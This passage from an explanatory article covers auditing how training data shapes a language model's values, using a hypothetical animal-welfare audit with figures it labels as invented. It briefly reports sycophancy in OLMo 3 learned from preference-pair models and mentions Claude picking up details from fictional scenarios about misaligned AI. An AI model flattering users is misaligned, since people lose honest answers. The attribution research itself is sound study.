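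The method is less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a vector in its activations instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but replaced it with a more general one that fitted the data better. Some traits may have no good description in words. SALVE's prompts can also include invented details. For example, one prompt recovered from data that researchers had selected for sycophancy included a complaint about carbohydrates. An auditor therefore needs to compare the results with prompts recovered from randomly selected data, which were almost always generic in the researchers' tests.

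### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an assistant regularly favours animals in conflicts with farmers, and an auditor suspects that the 5,000 essays in a nature magazine's archive are the cause. The auditor first has to measure the value, for example with paired answers like those in the animal-welfare fine-tuning study. A high score alone doesn't show that the essays caused it, since both models in that study favoured the pro-welfare answers even before fine-tuning. The auditor also needs to know how the assistant would have scored if it hadn't been trained on the essays, and the three claims differ in how much they depend on this.

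| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed | What retraining would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used the essays | A canary or watermark, long verbatim recall, or the developer's records | The model's outputs, and for most canary tests its probabilities | A measured false positive rate for tests on unmarked essays |
| The essays changed the model | Different answers to new questions with and without the essays | Checkpoints from before and after the essays, or the weights and training data | The difference itself, instead of an estimate |
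| The essays caused the value | A change in the value that other text about animals does not explain | All the training data, the training method and enough computing power | Whether the essays were necessary, sufficient or one of several causes |

A canary, a watermark or long verbatim recall can support the claim that a model was trained on a particular text, without any retraining. This evidence doesn't show whether the text influenced the model's views on animal welfare, since a model could recite an essay on otters without having any opinion about them.

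To test the claim of change, the auditor could compare checkpoints from before and after the model trained on the essays. That works only if the developer trained on them in one block, since a shuffled dataset mixes them with everything else. Alternatively, the auditor could estimate influence by finding a direction in the activations that separates pro-welfare answers from the others, then scoring the essays and a random sample of other documents. If the essays make up 0.001% of the data but 2% of the highest scores, they are good candidates for the cause. The auditor should also run a keyword search and rank documents by gradient size, to check that the result depends on more than the word "animal" or unusually large gradients.

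SALVE could help here too. If the prompt that best explains the essays states that wild animals matter more than profit, then the essays express that attitude and a model could learn it from them. We still wouldn't know whether this assistant did.

The claim about the value itself requires retraining, and removing only the essays isn't enough. Suppose the developer trains the assistant under four conditions, three times each. The following figures are invented:

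| Magazine essays | Other writing in favour of animals | Pro-welfare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | 72% |
| Removed | Included | 71% |
| Included | Removed | 70% |
| Removed | Removed | 58% |

If repeated runs of the same condition vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Removing the essays from the full dataset lowers the rate by 1 point, which could easily be chance. Adding them when the other writing is absent raises it by 12 points, or ten standard errors. The essays were enough to produce most of the value but were not necessary for it, because the other writing had the same effect. An auditor who ran only the first two conditions would have wrongly concluded that the magazine did not contribute to the value, while running only the last two would have made it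 look like the only source.

The auditor still wouldn't know which part of the essays mattered. A fifth condition could rewrite the essays to keep the facts about animals but remove the opinions. If the rate without the other writing falls from 70% to about 58%, the magazine's arguments produced the value. If it stays near 70%, the facts or the attention to animals produced it. The developer should also replace anything it removes with the same amount of ordinary text, so that the models differ only in content.

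The experiment can fail if the assistant learned the value from a teacher model through distillation. Removing the essays from the assistant's own training data would then change little, and the developer would also have to replace or retrain the teacher. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 arose in much the same way, through the models that wrote the preference pairs.

Few organizations could afford twelve pretraining runs of a large model. A developer can instead repeat a late stage of training from a saved checkpoint, or use smaller models, but the answer applies only to that stage or size. Making the finished model unlearn the essays is even cheaper. Matlin and colleagues consider it suitable only for screening, because suppressed behaviour can return and unlearning can damage related knowledge. They also warn that removing a document, giving it less weight and replacing part of a mixture are different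 interventions, so an estimate of one's effect doesn't establish the effects of the others.

Lack of access often rules out these experiments before cost does. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) distinguishes developers, who know the data and training settings, from outside attributors, who depend on what the developer discloses. In the studies published in 2026, outsiders' access varied greatly between models. OLMo 3 came with its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so Blank and colleagues could repeat a stage of its training with the labels reversed. Vetter and colleagues had the weights of Llama, Qwen and Gemma but not their pretraining data, so they had to use a substitute. When the developer of a commercial model releases neither weights nor training data, an outside auditor can often test only whether the developer used particular data.

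Developers can investigate their own models more thoroughly than outsiders can. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic traced some of Claude's hallucinations to particular datasets, from which the model had picked up details of fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. An outsider could have described the same hallucinations and perhaps guessed their source, but couldn't have removed those datasets and retrained Claude.
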